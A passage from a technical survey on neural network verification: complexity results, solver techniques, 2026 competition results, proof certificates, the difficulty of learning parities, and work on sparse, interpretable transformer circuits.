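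A better algorithm would have a running time of f(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, where d is the number of inputs and f is some function, so that d no longer affects the exponent. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. They translate a clique problem into a question about a network with one hidden layer. In the clique problem, the points of a graph fall into k groups, and the task is to choose one point from each group so that every two chosen points are joined. The network's number of inputs grows only linearly with k, so a better algorithm for networks would give one for cliques, and most complexity theorists think no such algorithm exists for cliques. Each further hidden layer moves the network problem up a level in a standard hierarchy of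 hard problems.

Froese and colleagues prove that checking a rule against a network is NP-hard even with a single input, if the depth is unrestricted. These networks can compute functions with exponentially many linear pieces, such as the repeated tent function.

They also proved that enumerating the pieces is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis has been disproved, so a much faster method may exist. The clique results depend on a different assumption, which the disproof does not settle.

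### Converting to two layers first

Two hidden layers can compute every CPWL function, but converting a deep network to two hidden layers doesn't make it easier to check. The conversion can make the network enormous, and networks with just one hidden layer are already hard to check.

The tent function applied 20 times has 1,048,576 linear pieces. A checker that goes through the pieces has to cover all of them, whether the network is deep or has only two layers. The two-layer network is also far wider.

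Enumeration checks a one-input network with two hidden layers in polynomial time, but checking deep one-input networks is NP-hard. A polynomial-time conversion from deep one-input networks to ones with two hidden layers would therefore prove that P equals NP. No such conversion exists, whether or not P equals NP, because the version of the tent with two hidden layers takes exponentially long to write down.

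### Checking rules that someone extracted

Rule-extraction software derives approximate rules from a trained network, often using heuristics and random sampling, so the rules need checking. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) covers rules of the form "if the input meets condition A, the output meets condition B". The conditions are combinations of linear inequalities, and A may also count conditions, as in "at least three of these five conditions hold".

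Deciding whether such a rule holds for a given ReLU network is coNP-complete. Wurm's proof encodes a 3SAT formula in a network with several hidden layers whose output reaches 1 exactly where the formula is true. The rule "on the unit cube, the output is below 1" then holds only if the formula is unsatisfiable. The problem remains coNP-complete when the inputs are bits, the weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, and threshold gates replace the ReLUs.

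A list of rules can also be checked without a given network. The list is consistent if some network obeys every rule in it, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. Deciding either property is coNP-hard. For consistency, the proof turns a 3SAT formula into two rules, one requiring the output to be 0 everywhere and the other requiring it to equal the formula's truth value on bits. A network can obey both rules only if the formula is never true.

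Consistency is easy to check in some cases. If gaps separate the regions where the rules apply, and each rule permits some output, a ReLU network can obey them all by taking a constant value on each region and interpolating across the gaps. Monotonicity rules, such as "raising x1 never lowers the output", are always consistent and never exhaustive, because every constant function obeys them.

Wurm also proves that a finite, consistent list of A-then-B rules can be exhaustive on real inputs only if the network is constant. A network that isn't constant has a small box on which its output has a nonzero slope and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly inside that box, and changing nothing outside it, gives a new network whose outputs in the box are all ones the old network already gave there. The new network therefore satisfies the same rules but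 computes a different function.

This is because these rules restrict the output without relating it to the input. They cannot express "the output equals x", which a Łukasiewicz formula can. On bits, however, one rule per row of the truth table fixes every output.

### How solvers work

Verification software searches for an input that breaks the rule and reports "safe" once it has excluded every possibility. Most solvers combine three steps.

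The solver starts by bounding each neuron's sum. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the neuron max(0, x1 + x2 − 3) has a sum between −3 and −1, so it always outputs 0 and the solver can delete it. A neuron that is always on is linear, so the solver can substitute its sum into the next layer. Only neurons whose sums can take either sign remain nonlinear.

The next step is a relaxation. Let an undecided neuron have a sum s between l and u and an output z. The exact relation between s and z is a bent line. The solver replaces it with the triangle

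z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. The relaxed problem is a linear program, and the largest output it allows is at least the true largest output. If even that value obeys the rule, the network is safe.

If it doesn't, the solver picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off. Each case has one fewer undecided neuron and often has tighter bounds on other neurons.

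The 3SAT networks show how these steps interact. Three variables can form eight clauses that differ only in their signs. The formula containing all eight is unsatisfiable, so the network's largest output is 7. Suppose the rule is that the output is at most 7.5. In the relaxation, max(0, 2x − 1) may take any value up to x, so the penalty can be zero at x = 1/2 and the upper bound on the output is 8. Splitting on the first variable's neuron leaves the bound at 8 in both cases. Splitting on the second variable's neuron as well lowers it to 7.5 in all four cases, which proves the rule.

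Each split sets a variable to roughly false or roughly true, much as a 3SAT solver would. The clause neurons never need splitting because the output subtracts them, so maximizing it pushes them onto the lower edges of their triangles, where the relaxation is exact. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the search has at most 2^100 cases, far fewer than the 2^600 conceivable activation patterns but still too many to go through.

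Sparse wiring helps if it separates the undecided neurons. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) uses a graph that joins two undecided neurons whenever they read a common input. The problem splits into one independent problem per connected part of the graph. If 100 undecided neurons form 50 separate pairs, a solver faces four cases per pair, or 200 in total, instead of 2^100. For separate pairs that also meet a regularity condition, the paper constructs a relaxation that is exact without splitting into cases. In the 3SAT networks, each neuron reads at most three inputs, but shared variables usually connect all the clauses, so the problem doesn't split.

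### What current solvers manage

In the 2026 verification competition, the winning solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It computes fast linear bounds on a graphics processor and then splits cases. Second was Vibecheck, with 3,108, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write over two months. Another entry, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits cases, so comparing it with the winner gives a rough idea of where splitting is needed:

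| test set | problems | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| malware classifiers | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| 3SAT networks | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| networks with destabilized neurons | 120 | 120 | 52 |
| image classifiers trained to be checkable | 60 | 38 | 11 |

The 3SAT set uses nearly the same network as the one described above, with one neuron per clause and two per variable, but puts the penalty on a separate output. It has 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four solvers got all of them right. These formulas are small enough to solve even though the general problem is NP-hard, which implies only that every polynomial-time method fails on some formulas, assuming P ≠ NP.

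How hard a network is to check depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that neurons with a fixed state become undecided, without changing the function the network computes. On the set of networks destabilized this way, the winning solver still solved every problem, but six of the ten solvers with results solved less than 80%.

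The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three solvers finished all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. Network size alone does not determine whether a check succeeds. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 problems on an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties allowed only a few pixels to change.

The problems in the last row of the table are still hard to solve, even though their six image classifiers were trained with a method meant to make them easy to certify. In a separate run on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994, including 14% of the problems for the network with the most timeouts. The competition's 60 problems were chosen to include many that timed out.

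### Proofs that anyone can check

The competition recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network on the input supplied. A wrong "safe" answer goes unnoticed unless another solver finds a counterexample or the organizers already know the correct answer.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a proof tree that copies the solver's search. Each branching point is a case split, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine its linear inequalities into a contradiction. Consider the claim that max(0, x + y − 1) never reaches 1.2 when x and y are at most 1. If the neuron is off, the output is 0, which is below 1.2. If it is on, a violation needs x + y ≥ 2.2, but adding x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 gives x + y ≤ 2. Each of these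 three inequalities has multiplier 1, and a checker needs only addition and multiplication to confirm the contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for every set of linear inequalities without a solution.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, extends the idea from the leaves to the solver's other steps. Tightening a bound, declaring a neuron always on and adding a new inequality each produce multipliers. These multipliers are exact fractions, so the solver can use fast, rounded arithmetic while a small separate program checks its work without rounding. A contradiction among inequalities in d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which keeps each step short. The paper gives small worked examples but no measurements on large networks.

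The whole proof can still be long because its size depends on the number of splits, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes can be exponential in the number of neurons. No proof format is likely to avoid this entirely. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time, verification would lie in NP as well as coNP, and the two classes would be equal, which few complexity theorists expect. The competition doesn't yet require proofs of "safe" answers, although Ladner and colleagues name that as a long-term goal.

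Exact proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. To account for this, the competition now counts an input as a full counterexample only if it satisfies the specification exactly and the output computed by one fixed piece of software breaks the rule with no tolerance. Near the boundary, different software can still give a different verdict.

### From a checking algorithm to a size bound

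We can also use faster checking algorithms to prove that certain functions need large networks. Williams's lower bound for one hidden layer and Nag's near-cubic wire bound for threshold circuits both rely on an algorithm that analyses circuits of some type faster than trying all 2^n inputs. A speedup by a factor of a large power of n can be enough for such a proof.

Such an algorithm implies that small circuits can't compute every function of moderate complexity. For some problems, a computer can check a yes-answer in about 2^n steps, given a certificate of about that length, but not in noticeably fewer steps. If small circuits could compute every function of moderate complexity, one of them could compute each bit of the certificate from its position. A verifier could then guess that circuit instead of the certificate and use the algorithm to check it in noticeably fewer than 2^n steps, which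 is a contradiction.

The algorithm's guarantee must hold for every circuit of the type, so fast results on competition problems don't count. In Nag's case, the algorithm estimates the share of inputs that a combination of up to four circuits accepts.

### From a depth bound to a failing input

Myrisiotis's algorithm for finding inputs on which a network fails comes from a proved bound. It covers networks meant to compute MAX_n, with n above 2^K, that have K hidden layers, integer weights and rational biases.

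A simple candidate for the largest of three numbers is

x1 + max(0, x2 − x1) + max(0, x3 − x1),

which has one hidden layer. At (0, 1, 1) it outputs 2 instead of 1. Here the failing input is easy to spot, but the algorithm has to find one for every network covered by the theorem, however wide.

The algorithm varies 2^K of the inputs and sets the others to 0. It then uses hyperplanes to divide the input space into regions on which the network without its biases is linear, and places 2^K + 1 test points in each region. The points lie so far from the origin that the biases have too little effect to matter. If the network were correct at every test point, its slopes would match those of the maximum in every region. The divisibility argument behind the depth bound shows that this is impossible, so the network is wrong at one or more test points, and the algorithm returns the first one it finds.

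Finding a violation takes polynomial time for each fixed depth K, although the exponent can grow with 2^K. Verification in general has no known polynomial-time method, but here the theorem guarantees that a violation exists, so the algorithm only has to find it. It is an open problem whether a single polynomial-time algorithm can handle every depth for which the bound holds, up to about log2(n) layers.

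## Whether trained networks contain small, readable rules

A network with 135 non-zero weights can compute the parity of 100 bits, but gradient descent, the standard training method, fails to learn this rule from examples. So training can miss a small network that computes a rule. Even when training does learn a rule, the weights may be too complicated for anyone to read the rule from them.

### Parity is easy to represent and hard to learn

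*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reports an experiment that trains a network to compute the parity of a random subset of d input bits. The network has one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, enough to represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

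Gradient descent has trouble learning parities because it changes each weight according to an average over many examples. With squared error, the target affects that average only through the mean of the product of the target and the network's sensitivity to that weight. If the target is a parity and the input has d bits, this mean is one Fourier coefficient of the sensitivity. The squares of all 2^d coefficients add up to the sensitivity's mean square, so a typical coefficient is only about 2^(−d/2) times the sensitivity's root mean square. For 30 bits, that is about one part in 33,000. An average over N examples has a random error of about 1/√N on the same scale, so detecting the coefficient takes about a billion examples per step.

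*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general theorem: an algorithm that can learn every parity using only approximate averages of the data needs exponentially many averages or exponentially fine accuracy. The examples themselves contain plenty of information, since each one is a linear equation, mod 2, about which bits the parity depends on. If no label is wrong, about 110 random examples almost always determine a parity on 100 bits, and the equations can be solved quickly.

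That theorem concerns an unknown subset, so it does not explain why standard training also fails on the parity of all the bits, which is a single fixed rule. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this failure already occurs at moderate sizes.

Training can also fail without dead ends. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different type of network, made of small tables of numbers joined in a tree, which can compute the parity of n bits as a tree of XORs. The paper proves that these networks have no bad local minima of the relevant kind. From a point where the network has half learned parity, a downhill path exists, but it has order at least n/2, so moving a small distance t along it lowers the error by at most roughly t^(n/2). For 100 bits and t = 0.1, that is 10^(−50).

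Special training setups get around the problem. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can learn any parity in polynomial time if it starts from weights designed for the purpose and uses very small batches of examples, which avoids the averaging. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that supplying intermediate answers also helps. Transformers, the networks behind language models, alternate layers of neurons with attention layers, which copy information between positions in a text. If the training data include the running parity after each bit, every step is an XOR of two bits.

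Ordinary training can learn parities of a few bits. For a parity of k bits hidden among d, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of d^(k−1) training steps, with one example per step. For d = 100, this means about 10,000 steps when k = 3 and 10^18 when k = 10. A variant that uses only the sign of the gradient needs about log d steps, but each step uses a batch of about d^(k−1) examples. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work in which gradient descent slowly amplifies the relevant bits while measured performance stays on a long plateau.

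### Random networks favour simple functions

Many rules are much easier to learn than parity, which is an extreme case. One proposed explanation is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so training tends to produce a simple function.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and a yes/no output. It can express almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, although even one repeat would be almost impossible if all functions were equally likely. Their fitted curve gives the r-th most common function a share of about 1/(89r), or about 1% for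 the most common one.

The frequent functions were all simple, in that a compression method could shorten their 128-bit truth tables a lot. More frequent functions also tended to have shorter logical formulas. The choice of random distribution for the weights made little difference. When the network was trained on part of a truth table, its error on the rest grew with the complexity of the target, and it did badly on random truth tables.

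Mingard and colleagues proved part of this the following year for a single threshold unit with n input bits and no bias. If the weights have random signs, the number of inputs on which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. With weights of size 2 and 1, for example, the four sign choices (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) give the output 1 on three, two, one and none of the four inputs. For seven bits, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128, compared with 2^(−128) if coin flips filled in the truth table. They also proved that, in very wide networks, lopsided truth tables become more likely with each added ReLU layer.

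A lopsided truth table always has a fairly short formula, because the formula can just list the rows with the rarer output. But a function with a balanced table can also have a short description. Parity is an example, and the proved bias toward lopsided tables does not favor it.

Both papers concern random weights. Their results apply to training only if gradient descent samples the weight settings that fit the data roughly in proportion to how common they are. Valle Pérez and colleagues state this assumption and call it informal.

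More recent tests of trained networks give mixed support. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* reports that ordinary ReLU networks trained on 1,000 of the 4,096 rows of a rule that depended on six of 12 bits got essentially the whole table right. Memorizing those rows and guessing the rest would have given about 62%, so the networks must have had a strong bias towards rules that ignore irrelevant bits. But when trained on 1,000 rows of a rule that depended on eight of 15 bits, the networks reached only 73%, although those rows determine about 98% of the answers once the eight relevant bits are known. A bias towards simple functions seems real in these small cases, but it is too weak to find the simplest rule reliably.

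### Forcing most weights to zero

Training can also enforce sparse wiring directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The neurons use a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU.

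To find the part of the model that does a particular job, they then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, a search deleted as many nodes (neurons and channels) as it could while keeping performance at a set level, freezing each deleted node at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predict code equally well.

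The quote circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any quote mark, another is positive for one type and negative for the other, and an attention channel copies the type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections in total, including 32 that do something other than implement this rule.

The best argument for treating such a circuit as a rule is that it can be used to predict failures. Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two. It detects open brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the circuit should miss very long nested lists. The full sparse model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. This circuit would have been much harder to trace without knowing the task, because its six channels have 283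 connections to the rest of the model.

Finding a circuit for a chosen task does not explain the other weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore samples single non-zero weights from the neuron layers and tests when each one matters. The method sets the weight to zero, finds the positions in a text where the model's predictions change, and has a language model write short conditions describing those positions. A condition passes if it holds at no more than half of all positions, switching the weight on only where it holds restores at least 75% of the weight's effect, and switching the weight on only elsewhere restores at most 25%.

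| model | share of weights that are zero | pass on one new sample of text | pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | about 99% | 35% | 15% |
| sparse, simple stories | about 98% | 17% | 10% |
| dense, simple stories | none | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | none | 5% | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes single weights at least six times easier to describe on the strictest test, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that holds up when tested. The test covers only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

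### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The search for small circuits can also mislead. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication published online, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was slight on one of three tasks. It then tested the search on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

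Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. The search used only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. Many of the circuits it found failed completely when the genders were the same, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the search examples, but they did not reflect how the model chose the pronoun. The replication deleted nodes by setting them to zero, which gives smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages and may be less faithful to the model. The replication attributes these failures to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

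Other extraction tools have a similar weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces a model's neuron layers with more readable ones. In a small Boolean model with a known circuit, the tool turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations with the same behaviour. The replacement could still be used to check a rule if it matched the model on every input. A match on only a narrow set of prompts doesn't show that the model follows the rule on other inputs.

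One way to avoid the search is to make the neurons readable. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) made the activity sparse and left the weights dense. Each of the model's five neuron layers has 8,192 ReLU neurons, of which only the eight most active pass on their output. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about whether the neuron would be active, against 61% for neurons in an equally capable dense model and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction, and the median was 12. Making the layer about 2.3 times as wide made up for reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight. The model was trained only on short children's stories.

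### Sparsity and separate parts

A network that learns several rules at once might also separate them into different parts if its wiring is sparse. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two binary numbers a and b. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushed many of them to zero.

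They switched off one weight at a time and recorded how much each of the five answers changed. For each rule, they kept only the weights that mattered most to it, at most a quarter of each matrix, and tested the remaining network. Without the penalty, this network lost some accuracy on its rule. With a strong penalty, far fewer weights were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy on that rule, while accuracy on the other rules dropped.

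The separation happened mostly near the output. Each weight was given a score that rises towards 1 as its influence concentrates on one rule. In the deepest of the three hidden-layer weight matrices, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with it. The first matrix changed much less, presumably because all five rules need similar information about a and b. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without making them zero, did not have the same effect.

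The parts also reproduced the combined rule a(a + b) when they were joined along a different path with their weights unchanged. This is good evidence that sparsity can separate rules, but knowing which weights a rule uses isn't enough to read the rule. The tasks are small, and the experimenters knew all five rules in advance.

### Learning the formula first

One can learn a rule as a formula and then build a network from it, rather than search a trained network for the rule. MACCHIATO, the algorithm by Ghoukasian and Kratsios described earlier, does this. It fits small formulas to a few bits at a time and joins them by XOR.

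The translation uses gates like those in the section on logical rules. The network's first hidden layer holds each bit and its negation, and the next three compute the ANDs, the ORs and the zigzag for the final XOR. Including the input and output layers, the network has six layers. It matches the formula exactly on every bit string, but further training can break the match.

The error bound given earlier, which shrinks like 1/√T for T examples, assumes that each stage corrects a function of at most log₂ n of the n bits. It also needs three other conditions:

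- The algorithm estimates each bit's influence, the chance that flipping the bit changes the answer, accurately enough.
- The bits it should choose stand out from the rest by a clear margin.
- Each stage gets fresh examples, whereas the algorithm in the experiments reuses them.

The bound is loose at small sizes. For a rule on eight of 15 bits, with one stage and 1,000 examples, the general form of the bound limits the error to about 52% if the unspecified constant is 1, while the measured error was 0.7%.

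The experiments compared the compiled networks with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and width on random rules. Ordinary training did better in seven of eleven settings. These six show the pattern:

| input bits | bits that matter | bits per stage | examples | compiled formula | ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 85% | 100% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 84% | 100% |
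| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 61% | 93% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69% | 63% |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99% | 73% |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 61% | 58% |

MACCHIATO does clearly better than ordinary training only when it can use all the relevant bits together. It does worse in the second row than in the fifth, despite having four times as much data, because each stage receives six bits and the rule needs eight. Ordinary training has no such limit and benefits from the extra data.

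The 23-bit case fails for another reason. The algorithm estimates a bit's influence from pairs of examples that differ only in that bit. A set of 4,000 random 23-bit strings contains on average about one such pair per bit, so the algorithm can hardly identify which bits matter.

When the answer is the parity of eight of 15 bits, flipping one of those eight always changes the answer, and flipping any other bit never does. MACCHIATO should therefore find the eight bits from the 1,000 examples in the fifth row, while under the conjecture above, gradient descent would need more than 100 million steps. MACCHIATO would fail completely on the parity of all 15 bits with eight bits per stage, because any eight bits alone give no information about the answer.

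A formula is also not always readable. Each stage produces an OR of ANDs, and the parity of eight bits takes 128 ANDs in that form, even though the rule is that an odd number of the bits are 1.

### Learning programs as networks

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) train a network, then extract a formula from it and prove the formula correct. Their rules concern objects and relations, such as "x has a father" or "y can be reached from x in at most six steps". Each program is a small circuit with up to 12 hidden neurons, which are sigmoid units rather than ReLUs. Training selects the circuit's connections using on/off switches. The same circuit runs on every object or pair of objects, so it applies to a graph of any size.

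To extract a formula, the software computes bounds on the circuit's values in each possible situation. In one learned circuit for "x has a father", the output is about −8.4 when there is no father and about 15.4 when there is one, so a positive output means that x has a father. A second check proves that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended one on every finite structure of the allowed kind, assuming exact arithmetic.

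The proof succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 on four supporting ones. All ten attempts at "has a father" passed, but only two of ten passed at reachability in six steps and one of ten at "x is a sister of y". For the sister relation, six attempts made no errors on the test data, but the software could prove only one of them correct, so test results alone are limited evidence of correctness for tasks like these.

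Once a circuit passes, later circuits can use it as an input. The circuit for six steps combines the earlier circuits for two and four steps.

The method needs the intended formula in advance because the checker compares the network with it. This shows that training can produce a network that provably follows a known rule, but the method doesn't discover unknown rules. MACCHIATO needs only examples, but it can guarantee only that the network matches the learned formula, not that the formula is correct.

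### From small tasks to large models

Researchers have repeatedly found parts of sparse networks that people can state as rules, which is reason for optimism. In the bracket example, the stated rule predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for. Gao and colleagues also found that enlarging a model while keeping its number of non-zero weights fixed made it better at predicting code and made its circuits smaller.

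The case against is mostly about scale and computation. At a fixed total size, sparser models are less capable. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is hard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both problems. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that there was "no guarantee that this approach will extend to more capable systems".

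The choice of tasks also matters. Closing a quote and adding two numbers both follow short rules, so it is not surprising that small circuits can do them. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. This is plausible because a counting argument shows that nearly all Boolean functions need very large networks, but the argument does not show whether a particular task, such as translation, needs one.

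Ordinary dense models may be more readable than sparse-training researchers assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using its own neurons as using the features that sparse autoencoders find. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. This finding would remove part of the reason for sparse training, although the weights between the few active neurons would still be dense.

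Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quote" channel and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary. Because explaining a frontier model completely would take too many resources, they suggest training a sparse model like this only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests.
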